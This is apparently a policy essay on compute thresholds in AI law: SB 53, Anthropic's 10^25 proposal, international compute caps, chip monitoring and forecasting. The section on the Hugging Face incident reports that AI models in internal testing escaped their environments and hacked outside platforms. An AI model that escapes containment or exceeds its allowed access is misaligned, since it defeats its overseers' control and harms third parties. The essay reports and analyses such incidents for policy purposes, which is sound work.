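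On the other reading, the line failed to give early warning. Models that were probably below it had already helped hackers break into telecommunications companies, doubled novices' scores on weapons planning and led OpenAI to activate its safeguards against biological misuse. The companies disclosed this voluntarily, not because of a rule based on 10^26. The legal definitions can also miss harm that builds up gradually. A thousand extortion cases costing $1 million each would do $1 billion in damage, but none would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. By September 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing attacks on multiple victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, so the concern about computer crime was justified, however much compute the models used.

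The first reading is a good argument against banning the agents of 2025, since a ban would have taken useful tools from many people to prevent harms that were serious but far from catastrophic. It is a weaker argument against requiring their developers to report test results, because those results are mainly useful to a government before a catastrophe happens.

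## The 2026 proposal to lower the line to 10^25

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* summarises a post from the same day in which Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, said the same. McCandlish also restated Anthropic's case for a regulatory threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the figure in SB 53.

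### What Anthropic disclosed

The evidence about earlier Claude models consisted of outside estimates, remarks about cost and a message to a newsletter writer. McCandlish's statement is stronger evidence, because Anthropic knows its own totals and he was speaking publicly for the company. His statement is also a little surprising, because Anthropic had said in the message to the newsletter writer, which Willison (2025) also recorded, that the models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be much bigger. Any successor below 10^26 used less than three times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated compute.

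The total apparently includes post-training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish clarified this on Twitter, and quotes Anthropic as writing that the models in many cases used "considerably less" than 10^26. Without the clarification, readers could infer little from the disclosure about the models' status under SB 53, which also counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

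McCandlish named no models and gave no totals. "Most" is a count of models, so small, cheap ones could make up much of the majority. His claim that some models below 10^26 advanced the frontier is more important, but he did not say which ones.

The accounting method could also change the answer. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then releases two improved versions, each after another 2 × 10^25 operations of training. SB 53 counts all of this compute, so the second improved version totals 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold. Counting only the compute added since the last release would put it at 2 × 10^25. The statement also leaves unclear whether larger Claude models generated training data for the smaller ones. SB 53 does not add a teacher model's compute to its student's total, but the answer matters for a compute cap, as it did for o4-mini and Kimi K2.

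Anthropic had mixed incentives in disclosing the figures. McCandlish said that laboratories keep them secret for competitive reasons and that disclosure had a downside. The company also admitted that many of its models fall below the main threshold in a law it had supported, an awkward admission that it had little reason to invent. But he also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, a flattering claim for a company that had gone public two weeks earlier.

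McCandlish concluded that compute is a less accurate guide to progress than people expected. He credited many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that capabilities could improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. Kaplan's post, a reply to an OpenAI proposal for limits based on pretraining loss, gives an example using two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests, although GPT-4.5 probably took several times as much compute. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scores come from different test configurations, but o3 also did better on software repair.

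### Which Claude models may be above 10^26

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes and training runs on LessWrong, guessed in a reply to backslashN which models fall on each side of the threshold. He thinks the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, below the threshold. McCandlish's statement about 2026 does not directly cover Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

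Nesov had previously estimated that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens. After the disclosure he reduced this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND then gives:

C ≈ 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

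That leaves 2.7 × 10^25 operations for post-training before the total reaches 10^26. The new figures cannot confirm McCandlish's statement, because Nesov chose them to fit it. They do show how wrong an informed outsider can be, since Nesov's earlier estimate was about four times as high and above the threshold.

If Nesov is right, the 10^26 line still covers Anthropic's strongest models and misses the tier below them, which is roughly what a regulator would want from a first filter. But models that strong may not stay above the line for long. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods developed since then need about a third as much compute for the same result. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, and any further improvement would bring the total below the threshold.

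SB 53 would lose some of its purpose if that happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better policy later. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations needs no transparency report, however capable it is. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a competitor with a similar model could choose not to.

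### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either.

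McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the law. OpenAI's own request to California, published in August, points to a different gap. OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information.

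Each explanation calls for a different change to the law. If the two models had used more than 10^26 operations, a lower threshold would have made no difference, and California would need rules for models in testing. If they had used less, OpenAI's amendment would not have covered them, because it applies only to frontier models. McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so his explanation must depend on somebody else's information about OpenAI's models. To be sure of covering the next such incident, a legislature would have to lower the threshold and also regulate models in testing.

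### California's two reviews

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026, and the Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on November 18. The agency worked with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, among them Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The report's main recommendations would:

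- have the state set baseline safety standards, with independent testing at every stage from training to release
- expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

The last of these is a cap in the strict sense, but it limits an activity rather than an amount of compute. It could apply to a model trained with 10^25 operations that was designing its successor, but not to one trained with 10^27 that was not.

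The report also proposes changing which companies the law covers. SB 53's heaviest duties depend on the previous year's revenue, so a company with little revenue could spend billions on training and still avoid them. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, endorsed the report's view that heavy investment in AI research should qualify a company as a large developer whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also welcomed "fixing scoping in existing state laws". Both comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions.

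California's Department of Technology is responsible for a separate review of the definition of a frontier model. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions.

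California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the Department of Technology to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as comments from industry, academics and open-source developers. The department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

On most of these criteria, 10^25 does at least as well as 10^26. It matches the European Union's threshold, and developers can calculate in advance whether a model will cross either line. Outsiders could also tell more easily whether some well-known agents exceed the lower one. Epoch AI's estimated range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is entirely above 10^25, but its upper end reaches 10^26. GPT-5 is a similar case. But any threshold has hard cases near it, and a lower one would create new disputes over smaller models.

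The department accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, several weeks before the Hugging Face incident and six months before Anthropic's disclosure, so the comments lack two of the most relevant pieces of evidence. The text of SB 53 reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory already includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

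### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because a more efficient developer has more models between 10^25 and 10^26, and he considers that appropriate. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, not just the size of a single training run. In his post, Kaplan proposes testing models' capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, measuring how much AI contributes to developing new systems, and giving independent evaluators access to a laboratory's internal processes.

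In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the lower figure in a draft federal bill circulating in Congress, which he called "Anthropic-written". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 as frontier models. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he renewed the criticism on November 30. He noted that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and argued that rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

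Anthropic's disclosure four days later undermined the comparison with 10^27. If some frontier Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Sacks's number may fit the next generation better. Nesov expects Anthropic's next, larger pretraining run, which he dates to January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

His point about start-ups is sound if the rule depends on compute alone. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million at Clark's prices, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and more companies will be able to afford it as chips become cheaper. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies this kind of "scope creep" even at 10^26, and treats the Department of Technology's annual review as the law's way of addressing it.

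Restricting the rules to large developers would remove most of the problem. If Anthropic's proposal used SB 53's revenue test, a company earning $50 million a year would be exempt however much compute it used. But McCandlish's reported remarks don't define "large", and the draft bill may differ from the proposal he described. Sacks's wording suggests that he either found no such limit in the bill or thought it too weak. The alternative test endorsed by AVERI would also deliberately cover some start-ups with little revenue and enormous research budgets, which are different from the small firms and independent developers whose costs worried Sacks.

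Companies that adapt other people's models also have some protection. At a threshold of 10^25, every modified version of Llama 3.1 405B would count as a frontier model, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, a start-up that fine-tunes Llama with 10^22 operations would not be a frontier developer, because Meta used nearly all the compute. The same reading may exempt the company in the earlier example that adds 7 × 10^25 operations to Llama, because its own share of the training would be below 10^26 even though the model's total would exceed it. A lower threshold would make this ambiguity matter more, because more open-weight models would start above it.

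The burden depends on what the law requires. Under SB 53, a developer that exceeds the compute threshold but doesn't meet the revenue test has to publish only a high-level transparency report for each model, which costs little compared with a training run of $7 million or more. Independent testing throughout training, as California's November report recommends, would cost much more. According to the governor's summary, the proposed baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", which strengthens Sacks's objection unless the legislation varies the duties by company size. If it doesn't, Anthropic could have more covered models than its competitors and still gain an advantage over the smaller ones, because it can spread the fixed costs over far more revenue.

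As chips get cheaper, more small companies will cross any fixed threshold, a problem that a test of company size addresses. Better algorithms also let more capable models stay below the threshold, and lowering it helps with that for a while. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI finds, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched with 10^25 about two years later. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would therefore need revision by about 2028. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 already fall below it, since each was trained in 2025 with less than half that compute.

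### The figures in state and federal law

California's threshold remains 10^26, and no change can take effect until the Legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with legislators from January 2027 to turn the November recommendations into law. His stated priorities are safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, and he has left open the possibility of adjusting the rules further as evidence requires.

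New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and California's SB 53 as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law follows the same general model, so it probably shares California's approach to compute.

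Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the bill also used 10^26 but allowed the Commerce Department to adjust the figure by regulation. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the largest would also have to hire licensed independent organisations to assess them continuously.

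| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Developers of models presumed or designated to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | 10^26, adjustable by regulation | The very largest developers |
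| Anthropic's proposal | Proposed since June 2026 | 10^25 | Large developers |

The FRONTIER Act's main advantage over SB 53 on this question is that it lets the department adjust the figure by regulation. If the department had held that power in December 2026, it could have begun to respond to Anthropic's disclosure without waiting for Congress. It could also have raised the figure, and might have done so if it shared Sacks's view.

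Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it would set minimum federal rules that states could exceed, and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. They consider fast federal legislation unlikely but possible, and think the states are more promising.

A federal law could still affect California's choice. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the state law's purposes allow. If Congress enacted 10^26, the department would have a reason to keep that threshold. To recommend 10^25, it would have to argue that the federal figure no longer identifies frontier models, and Anthropic's disclosure would be its best evidence.

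## Which agents each proposed cap would have stopped

The laws on frontier models let developers train any model as long as they meet reporting, testing or publication requirements. A few proposed international agreements would forbid training above a set amount of compute, with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. All of them aim to prevent superintelligence or AI that people cannot control, so any effect on the coding agents of 2024 and 2025 would have been a by-product.

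### The proposals and what they aim to prevent

The lowest current cap comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and limit further training of existing models to 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty is also meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, so it would restrict both compute and research into better algorithms.

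*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their buyers that could halt the training of uncontrollably powerful models. It is less definite about the cap, mentioning 10^25 as an initial ceiling often cited in regulatory proposals, above which models get closer scrutiny but are not necessarily banned. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, lists 10^25 as the earlier paper's strict limit. That is probably a fair reading, since Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

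Two proposals put the cap at 10^27 and start regulating at 10^25. One is *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti also co-wrote an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which regulates models from 10^21 and bans developing, possessing or using them above 10^24. Under that draft, companies would have had to switch off GPT-4. Miotti has backed two caps a thousandfold apart, which suggests there is little evidence for any particular number.

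Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes the other 10^27 proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He intends the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and doubts that a compute limit could prevent human-level AI unless it were quite low. He would regulate autonomous agents through liability law and risk tiers based on whether a model is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model strong in two would need registration before training and an approved safety case before release. A model strong in all three would also need advance approval of its safety and security plan. Aguirre counts o3 as strong in intelligence, so an agent built on it could fall into the strictest tier short of a ban, even though OpenAI probably trained o3 with less than a tenth of the compute allowed under the cap.

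Aguirre would also limit a running AI system to 10^20 operations per second. This would hardly have affected the agents of 2025. A model with Kimi K2's 32.6 billion active parameters performs about 6.5 × 10^10 operations per token, so the limit would allow roughly 1.5 billion tokens a second.

### Eighteen models and four caps

The table applies each cap to the models as their developers trained them. Confidence is high if the developer published parameter and token counts, medium if the estimate comes from hardware, cost or benchmark scores, and low if it depends mostly on guesses about the developer's plans and resources. Percentages are scores on SWE-bench Verified.

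A question mark means a plausible error in the compute estimate could reverse the answer. For estimates based on benchmark scores, a plausible error is up to a factor of five, the outer end of Epoch AI's 90% range. "Unclear" means the evidence favours neither answer.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Result as an agent | Allowed at 10^24 | At 10^25 | At 10^26 | At 10^27 |
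|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | About 3 × 10^23 | Medium | 60.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | High | 65.8% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | High | 42.0% (fixed procedure) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | High | 49.2% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | High | 64.2% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
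| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Up to about 5 × 10^24 | Medium | 62.4% | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Probably below 10^25 | Low | 68.1% | Unclear | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Medium | 62.3% | No | No | Yes? | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | About 3.6 × 10^25 | Medium | 49.0% | No | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | 24.5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
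| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low | 72.7% | No | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Probably 1 to 6 × 10^25 | Low | 69.1% | No | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Low | 74.9% | No | No? | Unclear | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Probably above 10^25 | Low | 63.8% | No | No? | Unclear | Yes? |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Low | 72.5% | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
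| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Probably 1 to 5 × 10^26 | Medium | 38.0% | No | No | No? | Yes |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 to 5 × 10^26 | Medium | Little data | No | No | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Medium | Time horizon of 110 minutes | No | No | No | Yes? |

A cap at 10^27 would probably have stopped none of these models. A cap at 10^26 would have allowed 12 of the 18 and stopped three, of which only Grok 4 was known to be a leading agent. If every doubtful case at 10^26 was actually above the cap, it would have stopped ten models, including every Claude model in the table, o3 and GPT-5. But that would require many errors in the same direction, and Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have to be wrong.

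A cap of 10^25 would have allowed seven models: o4-mini, if Epoch AI is right about its size, and all the open-weight models except Llama 3.1 405B. It would have stopped Llama, which solved fewer than a quarter of the software problems, but allowed Kimi K2, which solved almost two-thirds.

A cap at 10^24 would have stopped nearly every agent. gpt-oss-20b is the clear exception, though it would still have needed the inspectors' approval under MIRI's treaty. OpenAI's larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, might also have been allowed, because the lowest estimate of its training compute is below the cap.

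Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP reduces the best SWE-bench Verified score among the allowed models by 12 points, from 72.7% to 60.7%. At 10^25, the best score is 68.1%, or 65.8% without o4-mini. The 12-point drop probably understates the loss in capability, because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow kind of work, and gpt-oss-20b trailed Kimi K2 by much more on Aider Polyglot than on SWE-bench Verified.

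### Why MIRI would go so far below the frontier

MIRI does not consider the agents in the table dangerous in the sense that concerns it. It calls its cap conservative and set it well below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues for braking hard. It also thinks the danger may be fairly close, because AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and AI may be able to do frontier AI research on its own within a couple of years.

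MIRI's cap would also become less restrictive while the treaty was being negotiated. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect in one to two years, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, though it thinks recent progress has been faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 operations would by then match an earlier run of 3 to 9 × 10^24, which is roughly what was used to train Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5. So on MIRI's assumptions, its cap would let developers train new models about as capable as the open-weight agents of 2025.

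The treaty would also leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so no government could recall them. If the treaty had taken effect at the end of 2025, it would have stopped only later agents, and programmers could have kept using every agent in the table. In this respect it is milder than one of its precedents, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below the size of existing fleets and made the signatories scrap dozens of large warships.

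The cap would still have large drawbacks. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". A training run of 10^24 operations costs only about a million dollars, so the ban would apply to start-ups and well-funded university groups as well as the leading companies. Scher and colleagues add that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They would allow exceptions, some of them above the cap, for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, but a general coding agent does not obviously fit any of these.

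Whether the agreement is worth the loss of useful agents depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement, and if the chance is anywhere near that, a few years without better coding agents is a small loss. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny would see the agreement as a ban on useful tools whose known harms have been far from catastrophic. MIRI's uncertainty about how much compute a superintelligence needs also means that 10^24 might be enough to build one, and MIRI openly calls its choice a gamble.

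### Policing a low cap

A lower cap is harder to enforce because a developer can break it with fewer chips. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, assuming each chip runs at its top 16-bit speed throughout. At the same rate, 100 chips would take about 117 days. The table shows how many chips could reach each cap in that time, and what Koopmanschap and Barten found about detecting a site of that size if nobody is trying to hide it.

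| Cap | H100 chips needed to reach it in 117 days | How easily outsiders could find the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | Very large and hard to conceal |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | Mostly detectable by satellite, from its cooling equipment |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 | 100 | Fits inside a 12-metre container |

At the speed Meta achieved in practice, a developer would need about two and a half times as many chips, but the pattern would be the same. The evidence that satellites can find data centres comes mainly from one image classifier. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, about the power of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Small data centres are also harder to pick out from electricity records, because there are many more of them. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than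 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for 100 H100s.

Sales records help, but they leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Inspectors could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government hid it. Intelligence agencies may do better than these findings, which come from public sources. Scher and colleagues think the agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s without the host country's help.

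To cover smaller sites, the MIRI draft would require governments to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. MIRI concedes that this limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". New chips would be easier to control, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, so the main problem would be the chips already sold.

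Limits built into chips could eventually help. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a licensing system under which a chip would stop after a set number of operations until an authority renewed its licence. They expect developers could build a firmware version within a year, but a well-resourced government might be able to tamper with it. More secure hardware would take several years. A developer could also split a large run into pieces that each stayed within the limit. Google DeepMind has shown that training can work with a hundredth of the communication between chips previously needed, which makes it easier to spread a run across several small sites.

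Hidden sites matter less for the companies in the table than for secret projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot sell their models openly and could hardly have broken a cap for long without their customers noticing. A cap at 10^24 would probably have stopped most of their agents, but it would have been far harder to verify than a cap at 10^26 or 10^27, so it would have given much weaker assurance that no government was training something similar in secret. The higher caps would have allowed most of these agents.

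### How developers might have responded

Developers choose how much compute to use with the law in mind, so a real cap would have changed which models they trained. Under a cap of 10^25, Anthropic would not have trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it did, but it could have pretrained a smaller model and done more reinforcement learning. Five months later, two models from other companies, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with less than 10^25 operations, and in August gpt-oss-20b came within two points of it with less than 10^24. For this kind of work, the lower caps might have delayed agents by months rather than prevented them.

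The delay could also have been longer, because the smaller models may have learned from larger ones that the cap would have blocked. Under Aguirre's rules, the compute of any model that supplied training data counts toward the total of the model that learned from it. Counting GPT-4 and GPT-4o would put DeepSeek-V3 well over a 10^25 cap, because its pretraining data included some text generated by OpenAI's models. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because developers often don't know which model generated the text on a web page.

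Even under MIRI's treaty, developers could still have improved existing models through post-training. If the treaty had taken effect just after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, V3 would have remained legal, and DeepSeek could have trained it further with up to 10^23 operations. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1-Zero took at most 8 × 10^22 operations, so the compute limits alone would have allowed one of the main advances of that winter. To stop it, the inspectors would have had to keep that kind of reinforcement learning off the list of approved techniques.

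## Setting a cap from a forecast of what compute will buy

Proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because choosing a level requires a forecast. Someone who wants a compute cap to prevent a particular capability, X, has to reason roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can build a model with capability X using fewer than C operations.
2. A cap below C stops everyone from using C operations.
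3. Therefore, a cap below C prevents X.

Step 2 depends on enforcement. Step 1 is the forecast, which usually rests on evidence from existing models. If every model trained with fewer than C operations lacks X, and the trend suggests that X will appear at about C, that is good evidence of what C operations make possible with current methods. But a cap also has to work for methods that developers invent after it takes effect.

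### What the forecast assumes

The forecast depends on four assumptions, which the table compares with the record of 2024 and 2025.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and data stay about as efficient | Kimi K2 beat the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with perhaps a twelfth of its training compute |
| Post-training adds a small or predictable amount | Anthropic raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33.4% to 49.0%, probably through post-training alone |
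| Models gain little from extra compute at run time | gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 47.9% to 62.4% when it reasoned for longer |
| Tests can measure X | SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks worked for most of these agents but became unreliable for stronger ones |

The record contradicts the assumptions about algorithms, post-training and run-time compute. The assumption about measurement mostly held in those years and has weakened since.

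In their careful 2024 defense of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve models gradually, but not to let them "leapfrog" models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. But K2 scored 28 points higher than GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, though GPT-4.5 probably took about 75 times as much training compute. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.5, which had neither reasoning training nor K2's thousands of practice environments. Heim and Koessler could reply that the larger model would still win if both had the same post-training. That may be true, and it would be enough for a regulator trying to identify the strongest models. But a cap meant to prevent a capability altogether fails if a small model has it, even if a larger model would have been better.

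*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote, says that compute thresholds would become useless for prevention if developers kept reusing the same pretrained models and improved them through post-training that took little compute. The study found no sign of this, but figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest that something similar was already happening. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from them that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not said how much compute the post-training took, so it may have been a lot. A rule that counts every stage of training would at least include that compute.

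Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. A forecast fitted to earlier data would soon have underestimated progress.

More formal forecasts have a similar difficulty. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses two inputs, pretraining compute and release date, and links them to agent scores through a measure of general ability, such as the single factor that explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark results. Release date is a useful predictor because it stands in for everything that improves over time, including algorithms, data and post-training. Even if a cap held compute constant, release dates would keep advancing, so a forecast that uses both inputs would predict continued improvement in models under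 the cap.

### A threshold that falls every year

If better methods reduce the compute needed for X at a steady rate, the cap can fall at the same rate. Anderljung and colleagues suggested something similar for reporting thresholds in 2023. Starting from 10^26 operations in October 2023, the threshold after t years is:

C(t) = 10^26 ÷ r^t

Here r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Epoch AI estimates that r is about three. The table also shows two faster rates.

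| Yearly fall | October 2024 | July 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, the threshold in October 2024 would have been slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose upgraded version came out that month. The estimate's error is far larger than the gap, so public evidence can't establish which side of the threshold the model was on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimated at 3.4 × 10^25, would probably have been over the threshold, which would have fallen to about 2.3 × 10^25 by the model's release in February 2025.

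The open-weight agents would have been well below the falling threshold. Kimi K2 used 3.0 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold at its release. The threshold would not fall to K2's level until about January 2027, 18 months after its release. To stop K2 on the day it came out, a regulator in 2023 would have had to choose a threshold that fell nearly eightfold each year.

A regulator who cut the cap tenfold each year would have stopped K2 and almost every other agent in the record. By October 2026, the cap would have been 10^23 operations, which cost about $69,000 at Clark's prices. Errors in the rate compound, so after three years a cap cut threefold each year would be 37 times as high as one cut tenfold.

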